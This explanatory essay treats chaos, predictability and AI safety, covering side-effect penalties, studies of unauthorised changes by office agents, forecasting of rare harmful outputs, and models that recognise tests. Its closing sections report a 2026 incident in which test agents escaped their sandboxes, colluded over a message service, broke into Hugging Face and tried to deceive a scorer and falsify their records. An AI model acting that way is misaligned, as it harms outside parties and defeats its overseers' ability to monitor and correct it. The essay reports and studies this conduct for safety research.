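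They tested this explanation with versions of Pangu-Weather that used different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps made skilful forecasts for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, errors grew more like those in physical simulations, but the forecasts were skilful for only 2.0 days. The one-hour version also has to reuse its own output 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up. In a cleaner test, on a simple set of equations with slow and fast variables, networks trained on complete data predicted the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained on only the slow variables at widely spaced times.

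Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, examined four newer models that generate many possible forecasts instead of one. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over five days, as they should, but the models did not reproduce the rapid early growth well. The comparison used a single starting date in June 2021.

If Vonich and Hakim are right, large weather patterns could be predictable a month or more ahead, although nobody yet knows how to find the necessary starting states in advance. An agent that needs only the broad pattern could then plan further ahead than one that needs to know where a particular storm will be.

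### Planning without a long forecast

Heninger and Johnson claim that extra intelligence helps less when a task depends on predicting a chaotic system. Critics object that if chaos prevented planning, people couldn't plan either, yet they have reached the Moon and live in Antarctica. This is a good objection to the view that chaos makes intelligence useless, but Heninger and Johnson explicitly reject that view. The remaining dispute is about how many important tasks depend on predicting chaotic systems, and whether people have already found most of the regularities that a better planner could use, and chaos theory does not answer either question.

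AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman based on Swedish data, in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher measured cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They infer that intelligence matters less in jobs with longer time horizons, so people with specialised AI tools might be able to compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts suggests that leaders may instead need other qualities, such as charisma, even if that means somewhat less intelligence. It also doubts the conclusion because people are bad at many things that do not seem inherently unpredictable.

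An agent can often avoid the chaotic part of a problem. Heninger notes that professional pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it safely, so the ball spends little time bouncing unpredictably. Similarly, a government can reduce hurricane deaths by ending subsidies for houses on exposed coasts, without having to forecast each storm months ahead.

When an agent cannot avoid chaos, it may be able to correct errors before they grow. In Lorenz's doubling rule, a value that starts at ⅔ stays there, but any deviation doubles at each step. Suppose an agent measures the value to within 0.001 at each step and pushes it back towards ⅔ by the deviation it measured. The remaining error is at most 0.001, which doubles to 0.002 before the next correction. The agent can therefore hold the value near ⅔ for ever with pushes no larger than 0.003, even though a forecast based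 on one such measurement would be useless after seven steps.

Fast control can therefore make up for poor prediction. Engineers use this in experimental fusion reactors, where high-speed controls hold a chaotic plasma that would otherwise escape within milliseconds. In the example, the error stays below 0.032 even if the agent corrects only every fifth step, but it can spread over the whole range from 0 to 1 if the agent waits ten steps.

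### Steering with a small push

Some critics go further and say that sensitivity gives an agent power, because a tiny push now can have a large effect later. Under the doubling rule, a push of about half a millionth changes the value by one half after 20 steps. But to bring the value within a tenth of a target, the agent must know the present value to about one ten-millionth, because any measurement error grows as fast as the effect of the push. The agent must also know the rule precisely, and any unexpected disturbance larger than one ten-millionth early on would make the value miss the target.

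The GraphCast experiment shows how such steering could work, because small adjustments to the starting state made the model follow a chosen course for weeks. The same adjustments had much less effect in Pangu-Weather, which suggests that an agent with a slightly wrong model of the world would also miss its target.

An agent that can keep intervening needs much less precision, because each new push can correct earlier mistakes. It must keep its access, though, because errors grow again once the corrections stop. AI Impacts makes the same point about weather, which people might influence by seeding clouds but could control only by adjusting their methods every day.

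Opponents make steering harder still. A less intelligent opponent who reacts quickly can cancel a small push before it grows. The opponent can also base some decisions on random numbers that the agent cannot predict or influence. The agent may still win, but it would have to keep watching and responding, or disable the opponent.

### What designers can approve in advance

An agent that corrects as it goes may need to predict only a few steps ahead. Designers who must approve it once, before it starts, can't make corrections later. They can calculate that the agent in the example will hold the value within 0.002 of ⅔, but they can't predict whether its hundredth push will be upwards or downwards, because that depends on tiny errors in measurements it hasn't yet made.

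This resembles Vingean uncertainty in that the designers can predict the result but not the agent's actions. But this agent follows a simple rule that its designers could write themselves, so its actions are unpredictable because of chaos in the world, not because the agent is more capable than they are.

The designers have lost nothing if only the final result matters, but they have a problem if the actions can also do harm. Even then, they can sometimes limit the actions' combined size without predicting each one. No push in the example exceeds 0.003, so a thousand pushes add up to at most 3. An agent that can hire people, buy companies or write software has no such simple limit, and the situations it meets will determine which of these it does. Designers would have to restrict its actions or find a way to penalise harmful side effects.

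Designers can also avoid approving everything at once. If they review the agent's work every day and can stop or reverse it, they need to predict only what could go wrong in a day. Their disadvantage comes from having to decide in advance, and if they keep control, they can correct mistakes as they go, as the agent does. This works only if they notice the harm in time and the agent does not prevent them from intervening.

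Designers can sometimes specify an objective exactly without being able to predict the environment. The makers of a thermostat, for example, can say exactly what they want from it without forecasting the temperature of the room. This is a counterexample to the view, held by some writers, that the unpredictability of complex systems makes it practically impossible to give an AI an objective that it won't game. Objectives for more general systems are harder to write, but usually because they are poor proxies for what people want. For example, a reward for nerdy writing might also favour mentions of goblins, and better forecasts of the world would not correct that.

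### When the agent loses control too

The agent's advantage disappears if it starts something that it cannot correct. Suppose it releases a fast-breeding insect to control a crop pest, and the insect spreads too widely for the agent to control. The agent then needed to forecast the consequences in advance, just as its designers do, and faced the same limits. It may still have better data and models, but in a chaotic system even much better ones let it predict only slightly further ahead.

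An agent that wanted a particular outcome would have reason to avoid actions with unpredictable effects, since they might not produce that outcome. But this applies only to effects the agent cares about. If its objective rewards only a good harvest this year, it has no reason to worry about what an insect it releases does to a distant forest in ten years. Chaos would prevent both the agent and its designers from predicting damage to the forest, but only the designers would care about it.

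### Systems that adapt

An intervention in a complex system can go wrong even without chaos, because the system's parts adapt to it. The machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls these complex adaptive systems and gives several examples. A city builds highways to relieve congestion, but they attract so many new drivers that traffic gets worse. A park introduces a predator to control an invasive species, but it also eats native ones.

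Steinhardt argues that neural networks are also complex adaptive systems, whose layers and weights adapt to one another during training. Engineers usually make a machine reliable by building it from separate modules and adding spare parts. A network's parts depend on each other too much for this to work well, and having several parts that do the same job makes it harder to analyse. He also warns that a system can develop goals nobody gave it, such as self-preservation, as organisations often do. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses complex systems to explain why it is hard to predict how AI systems will respond to outside pressure.

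One objection is that neurons in a network, unlike drivers or animals, are not agents that pursue their own interests. Steinhardt answers that groups of neurons might come to behave like agents, much as a compulsion in a human brain can resist attempts to get rid of it. Steinhardt adds that a network belongs to a larger system that includes its users, who respond to new safeguards by looking for prompts that get around them.

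The second answer is more convincing because it doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. A finished model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so much of the adaptation after release comes from outside the network. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Steinhardt accepted that resistance to change and emergent goals were not yet common in neural networks.

He recommends that developers start with strict oversight instead of tightening it gradually. Weak oversight might teach a model to deceive its overseers a little, and each improvement in oversight would then train it to deceive them better, just as low doses of antibiotics can breed resistant bacteria. Ofria's self-copying programs, which evolved ways around one test after another, make this danger plausible. One reader objected that no oversight will be strict enough once a model is much more capable than its overseers.

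However, adaptation doesn't always make outcomes less predictable. Steinhardt describes how people became more careful during the COVID-19 pandemic when cases rose and less careful when they fell. For parts of the pandemic, this kept the average number of people each infected person infected close to one. As a result, many policies had surprisingly little effect, but someone who understood the feedback could have predicted that average fairly well.

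### Learners that adapt to one another

An agent that corrects its own errors can stabilise a system that follows fixed rules. But if the system contains another learner, each learner's corrections change what the other has to respond to. Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer showed in 2002 that this mutual adjustment can produce chaos even in rock-paper-scissors.

In their version, the winner gets 1 point and the loser gets −1. In a tie, the first player gets ε and the second gets −ε, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. Each player chooses moves at random, with probabilities that change through learning. If xᵢ is the first player's probability of choosing move i, then

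(1/xᵢ) dxᵢ/dt = expected score of move i − player's average score.

Moves that do better than average become more common, and the others become rarer. The second player learns in the same way, with probabilities y₁, y₂ and y₃.

A short calculation shows why they never settle down. Whatever the opponent plays, one of a player's three moves wins, one loses and one ties. The first player's three expected scores therefore add up to ε, and the second player's add up to −ε. Let u be the first player's average score, so that the second player's is −u. Adding up the growth rates of all six probabilities gives

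(ε − 3u) + (−ε + 3u) = 0.

The product x₁x₂x₃y₁y₂y₃ therefore never changes. It is largest when every probability is ⅓, the balanced strategy recommended in game theory, so players who start anywhere else can never reach that point. No probability can fall to zero either, because the product would then be zero. The players must keep changing their strategies for ever within a limited region.

This is not enough to produce chaos. If ties are worth nothing (ε = 0), the motion is regular. Sato and colleagues found that when ε is not zero, some starting strategies lead to chaotic play, in which neither an observer nor the players can forecast the probabilities far ahead.

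The averages are still predictable. Because no probability can fall to zero, none can grow or shrink indefinitely, so all three moves must earn the same average score in the long run. That is possible only if the opponent plays each move a third of the time on average. An observer could confidently predict how often a player would choose rock over the next year, but not how likely rock would be on a particular day.

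These results assume that the players learn in very small steps and forget nothing. Galla and Farmer (2013) studied a more general learning rule in games with many moves and randomly chosen scores. Some games settled into a single pattern of play, others had a huge number of stable patterns, and in the rest learning was chaotic. Chaos was common when the players had opposing interests and long memories. Chaos is therefore a realistic possibility for competing AI systems, but its importance depends on how they learn.

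### Experiments with language models

Language models can respond to one another in a conversation even when their parameters stay fixed. In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) ran two copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, for 200 rounds. Either the copies worked alone, they exchanged messages, or only one sent messages to the other. The researchers sorted the outputs into categories and counted how often one category, labelled D, appeared.

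With almost no randomness in the choice of words, about 4% of a copy's outputs were in category D when it worked alone. When it received messages from the other copy, which did not read its replies, its share rose to about 25%, while the sender's stayed at about 4%. Studying either copy alone would not have revealed this increase. When both copies read each other's messages, both produced many more category D outputs.

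The order of the messages could matter too. In one example, the researchers sent GPT-2 five prepared questions, four about hurting people and one about whether vaccines are bad. With the vaccine question last, the model answered that hurting people was fun and vaccines were bad. When the researchers reversed the order, it answered that vaccines were good and gave mostly "no" answers to the questions about harm.

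Neither result is evidence of chaos. Reversing five messages is a large change, and Li and colleagues did not measure whether tiny differences grow. Recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as live ones, so the effect did not require mutual adaptation. GPT-2 lacks the training that makes current chatbots follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so the size of the effect may be very different in them.

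*Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) examines much smaller differences, the rounding errors in a language model's calculations. It identifies some regions where a small change to the input leaves the output exactly the same, some where the output is extremely sensitive, and some where changes to the input outweigh the rounding errors. The paper suggests that this sensitivity could make groups of cooperating models less reliable, since one model's output becomes another's input. Whether a group amplifies or corrects such an error would depend on how the models respond to one another, as it does for players in rock-paper-scissors.

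## Whether side effects of a learned policy can be found before it is used

A side effect is a change a policy makes to the world that its objective neither rewards nor penalises. An agent can do exactly what its designers asked and still cause serious side effects, so even a perfect score on the task does not show whether it causes any. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues explained why these effects are hard to rule out. An objective covers only a few features of a large world, and an agent that maximises it gives no weight to the others. If a robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly, breaking a vase in its path does not reduce its reward. Its designers can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but that penalty would not cover other objects, such as a lamp in the next room.

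### A general penalty for changing the world

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study penalties for disruption of any kind, so that designers need not list every vase and lamp. At each step the agent receives

r − β d(s; s′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state of the world after the agent's action, and s′ is a baseline state. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and the weight β determines how heavily to penalise that deviation.

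Suppose a short route earns 1.0 but destroys something the agent would need for another goal, reducing the most it could achieve on that goal from 0.9 to 0. A detour earns 0.9 and leaves the other goal intact. If the penalty is β times the loss, the short route is worth 1.0 − 0.9β, and the agent takes the detour when β is above about 0.11.

The weight β can also be too high. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. Suppose the omelette earns 1.0 and breaking the eggs reduces the agent's score on some other goal by 0.9. An agent that does nothing earns 0, so it will make the omelette only if β is below about 1.11. With any weight between 0.11 and 1.11, the agent spares the vase and still makes the omelette. This range is narrower when the detour is longer. If the detour earned just 0.3, the agent would break the vase at any weight below about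 0.78, however much the owner valued it.

### What to compare the world with

An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can go wrong in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to cross the room. Without a penalty, it does so and leaves the dish alone. With a penalty for departing from the starting state, it takes the dish off the belt, because otherwise the customer would eat the sushi and change the world irreversibly.

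The baseline could instead be the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent no longer interferes. But suppose its task is to rescue a vase that would otherwise break at the end of the belt. After collecting its reward, the agent can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt and letting it break.

Alexander Turner and colleagues compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing at its latest step. This method penalises each change once, when the agent makes it, and undoing a good deed does not reduce the penalty. Comparing only the immediate results would miss delayed effects, since a vase is still intact when the agent puts it on a conveyor belt that will later break it. The designers therefore have to compare two simulated futures, one after the action and one after inaction.

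### How to measure the difference

One measure of deviation is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible action then costs the maximum of 1, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state x:

d(s; s′) = (1/N) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

N is the number of possible states. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't.

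Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either intact or broken, and nothing else in it can change. The room has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Breaking one vase makes half of them permanently unreachable, which gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second raises the total to 0.75, and breaking all ten raises it to 0.999. The penalty is therefore higher for ten broken vases than for one, but the tenth adds only about 0.001, so an agent that had already broken nine would have almost no reason to spare the last.

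Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) sets it out, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|,

where a₀ is the baseline action, such as doing nothing, and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to achieve on auxiliary goal i after action a. Designers can divide this by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, a₀), so that the weight does not depend on the units. For the short route in the example, the penalty would then be 1 instead of 0.9.

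The auxiliary goals need not be things anybody wants. Designers hope that an action people would mind, such as wrecking a room, will also affect the agent's ability to pursue many goals chosen without that room in mind. This is not guaranteed, because if no auxiliary goal depends on a vase in the room, the agent is not penalised for breaking it.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. It would penalise an agent for taking control of a company's computers, because the agent could then pursue most of its auxiliary goals more effectively. But it would also heavily penalise a self-driving car for steering round a bend, because the car would go off the road if it did nothing. Relative reachability penalises only losses, so it would penalise neither the steering nor the takeover.

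Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of baseline and measure on small grid worlds. Two of the measures, relative reachability and attainable utility, avoided all the tested faults when combined with the step-by-step baseline. The researchers do not claim a complete solution, since other bad incentives may exist. In a grid world, a program can list every state and work out what the agent could reach from it, which is impossible for an agent that can, for example, send email.

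### When every action changes everything

In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes almost every detail. The air a robot disturbs on its detour may eventually help determine which town a storm hits. A penalty on differences in detail would then be about the same for every action, so it would not discourage any particular one. Measuring what an agent can still achieve avoids much of this problem, but not all of it, because a storm also affects what the agent can achieve.

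Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of hitting a certain town whatever the agent does. The attainable value of one goal is 1 if the storm misses and 0 if it hits. The designers simulate one future with the action and another without it. In 18% of such pairs (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), the storm hits the town in only one of the two futures. If the designers average the size of these differences, even a trivial action gets a penalty of 0.18. If they average each set of futures first and then subtract, the penalty is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Attainable utility preservation subtracts the averages, because each Qᵢ is already an expected value.

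Chaos doesn't make a general penalty for side effects impossible, but averages can include only the effects that somebody's model of the world predicts. If an agent releases an insect and its model doesn't predict that the insect will spread, the penalty won't include the spread. The penalty can make an agent take account of effects that it foresees and would otherwise ignore, but it can't reveal effects that nobody foresees.

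### Language-model agents in an office

Some researchers who work with language models list the permitted changes rather than the forbidden ones, and count any other change as a side effect. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) did this for 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised. They also allowed a few bookkeeping changes in every task. A program then compared what the agent had done with what was allowed.

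One user asks the agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails fit that description, so the agent should ask which one. Another user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and some agents also comment on a linked internal ticket.

Eleven models attempted every task once. They achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorised change, but this figure includes ambiguous tasks, where every run counted as a success because there was no goal to fail. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs went beyond what the user had authorised (95% interval 2.2% to 6.4%).

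A model's success rate was a poor guide to how often it made unauthorised changes. DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal in 87.6% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 23.9%, while GPT-5.4 achieved it in 88.1% and made such changes in 7.5%. Side effects were about twice as common when items depended on one another, such as recurring meetings, or when related items were spread across several tools.

People don't always agree on what a request permits. Three annotators checked a sample of changes without knowing the program's verdicts. A majority took a clear view on 78 changes, and this matched the program's verdict on 72 of them, but there was no majority on some other changes. If only changes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls to 7.6%.

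In a smaller study with three models, the researchers also instructed the agents to ask for confirmation. This cut unauthorised changes by 52% to 71%, but lowered the success rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Choosing β involves a similar trade-off between success and side effects.

A list of permitted changes is practical when an agent can do only a few kinds of things. It would be much harder to write for an agent that runs a business, and somebody would still have to check what the agent does in situations the tests didn't include.

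### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without causing any harm. If its chance of causing harm on each run is p, the probability of 1,000 harmless runs is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 0.3%. At the usual 95% confidence level, the test therefore rules out rates above about 0.3% but not lower ones. An agent that caused harm at a rate of 0.3% would do so about 30,000 times in 10 million uses.

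| Clean test runs | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures in 10 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 30 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, or even zero. But to be 95% confident that the expected number of failures in 10 million uses is below one, a developer would need about 30 million test runs without a failure, three times the number of uses. The calculation also assumes that test runs are independent and resemble real use.

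### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test that produces no failures can still provide information about how likely they are. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt might get a harmful one on the thousandth. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that a request will get a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. For a particular harmful answer, they can calculate this from the probabilities the model gives to each successive piece of text, without waiting for the answer to appear.

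They then look at the riskiest requests. Under fairly general conditions, the extreme values in a large sample follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel pattern, for a transformed version of the probabilities. It implies that

−ln p(n) = K/nᶜ,

where p(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n reaches or exceeds. They estimate the constants K and c from the ten riskiest requests in the test.

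Suppose one request in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of producing a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, and according to the formula, it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in n.

| Number of requests | Forecast chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest one |
|---|---|
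| 1,000 (tested) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A tester who took one answer to each of the 1,000 requests would very probably see no failure. According to the forecast, a few requests among a million could produce one fairly readily. The probability of at least one failure can also be high even when no single request is especially risky. It equals 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the elicitation probability of request i.

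Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all their settings. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong. Underestimates give developers false reassurance, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests.

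They also forecast whether different instructions from developers would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average. Forecasts are most useful when the bad answer has not yet been the more likely one in any test. In those cases, the error rose to 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does in practice.

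This is good evidence that developers can forecast some failures before they see one. However, the largest extrapolation the researchers checked was a thousandfold, and popular chatbots receive billions of requests. A forecast based on ten requests is also sensitive to which ten are in the test. Like the forecasts made before fine-tuning, the method works only for behaviour that somebody has already named.

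### Situations unlike the tests

Jones and colleagues' forecasts assume that future requests will be of the same kind as the test requests. People trying to misuse a model adapt to its defences, and ordinary users find new uses for it.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested agents in a clean version of a simulated world and in versions with hazards, keeping the instruction and the correct result the same. Across 16 models, the hazards lowered the pass rate by 38.2 percentage points. For 12 of the 13 models that made four attempts, the pass rate with hazards was lower than in a single attempt without them, even when one success in four counted as a pass. These figures measure failed tasks, not side effects, but they show that a low failure rate in a clean test may not carry over to a messier world.

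### Policies that react sharply to small changes

A new situation can look like a familiar one. In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured Lyapunov exponents for trained policies that control simulated machines and bodies. They trained three leading algorithms on seven tasks, using three seeds for each, and tracked the effects of tiny changes in the starting state over 1,000 steps.

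When no policy was in control, small differences neither grew nor shrank exponentially. With a trained policy in control, they grew exponentially in all four tasks that involved a walking or running body. In one example, changing a walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to very different motion after about 50 steps and large differences in total reward. The policies performed well on average, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

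In simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the algorithms corrected small differences. The third, Dreamer V3, produced mild chaos, but its rewards stayed stable because the pole kept moving within a range that earned high scores.

Despite this kind of chaos, testers can still estimate how often the walker falls by starting it from 1,000 random positions. But they can't test a few typical positions and assume that the ones in between are safe. Young and Pugeault also changed the training of Dreamer V3 to penalise the growth of small differences, and report that this significantly reduced the chaos.

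### Models that recognise a test

Even a large random sample is misleading if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it, as Ofria's self-copying programs did. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary uses, but detects 99.9% of tests and always behaves well in those. It has about a 99% chance of passing all of 1,000 tests. Testers using the earlier calculation would rule out a failure rate above 0.3%, but the true rate of 1% would produce 100,000 failures in 10 million uses. More tests of the same kind would probably make the testers more confident in their wrong estimate.

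A model can also behave worse when it recognises a test. If it detects that a program will score its work, it may put its effort into deceiving that program, as happened on a large scale in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. For this one, it had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in closed environments that were supposed to keep them off the internet and apart from one another.

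Some of the tasks appear to have been unintentionally impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among these 198. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a service meant only to supply them with software. Agents reached the internet, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that gave them access to parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

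The score depended on solving the task and did not count damage to another company's systems, so that damage was a side effect. It happened during a test of what the models could do. Testing an agent this capable can itself cause harm, so the testers have to consider side effects before they begin.

METR concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. They had already found a way to produce the answer to any task. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI's version made no such check. A forecaster who knew exactly what the scorer rewarded could therefore have predicted their behaviour wrongly, because the agents were responding to what they believed it rewarded.

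OpenAI says instead that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR's explanation seems better supported for the main attack, since agents that can already produce the answers have little reason to steal them. METR's investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, but they spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and could not run the main model. Some agents did ask one another for material about the test in the first days, so both motives may have played a part.

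The incident also shows what happens when runs are not independent. More than 90% of the agents that were already active on the message board when the attack began soon joined in. If each of 1,000 isolated agents has a one-in-1,000 chance of starting an attack, about one will attack on average. If 90% of the agents join whenever anyone starts, the average is about 570, because there is a 63% chance that at least one agent starts. Testing the agents one at a time would not reveal the larger number.

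In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software used in its products. The test was therefore a poor guide to how often customers would see such behaviour, and it probably overstated the risk.

### Which parts people had foreseen

OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents. Most of these elements had already appeared, though the combination may have been unexpected. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that occurs in all current leading language models.

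There were also more specific warnings. On 8 May, an agent in training tried to get onto the internet when it could not reach the files it needed. Within days, agents were leaving notes for one another. By 26 May, some had got online and were using Hugging Face credentials that other people had accidentally made public. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test but decided they did not need to stop it. In early July, they discovered agents had taken over the software service. They rebuilt it, blocked the weakness they had found, and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

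Someone who had seen all these reports together could reasonably have predicted that agents would get out again, and perhaps that they would turn to Hugging Face. The connection is easier to see afterwards, and the leaders handling incidents did not know at the time how significant the messages between agents were. OpenAI later reviewed one training run that contributed to the main model, and found that the model being trained had probed its surroundings without authorisation more often as training went on. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

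The details were much harder to foresee. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, describes what she got wrong when the investigation began. She knew that agents had broken into Hugging Face, but she expected a few separate escapes or one small group, and she assumed that the agents wanted the answers. She also did not expect them to risk failing their own tasks to help other agents, or to go to such lengths to falsify the records of what they had done.
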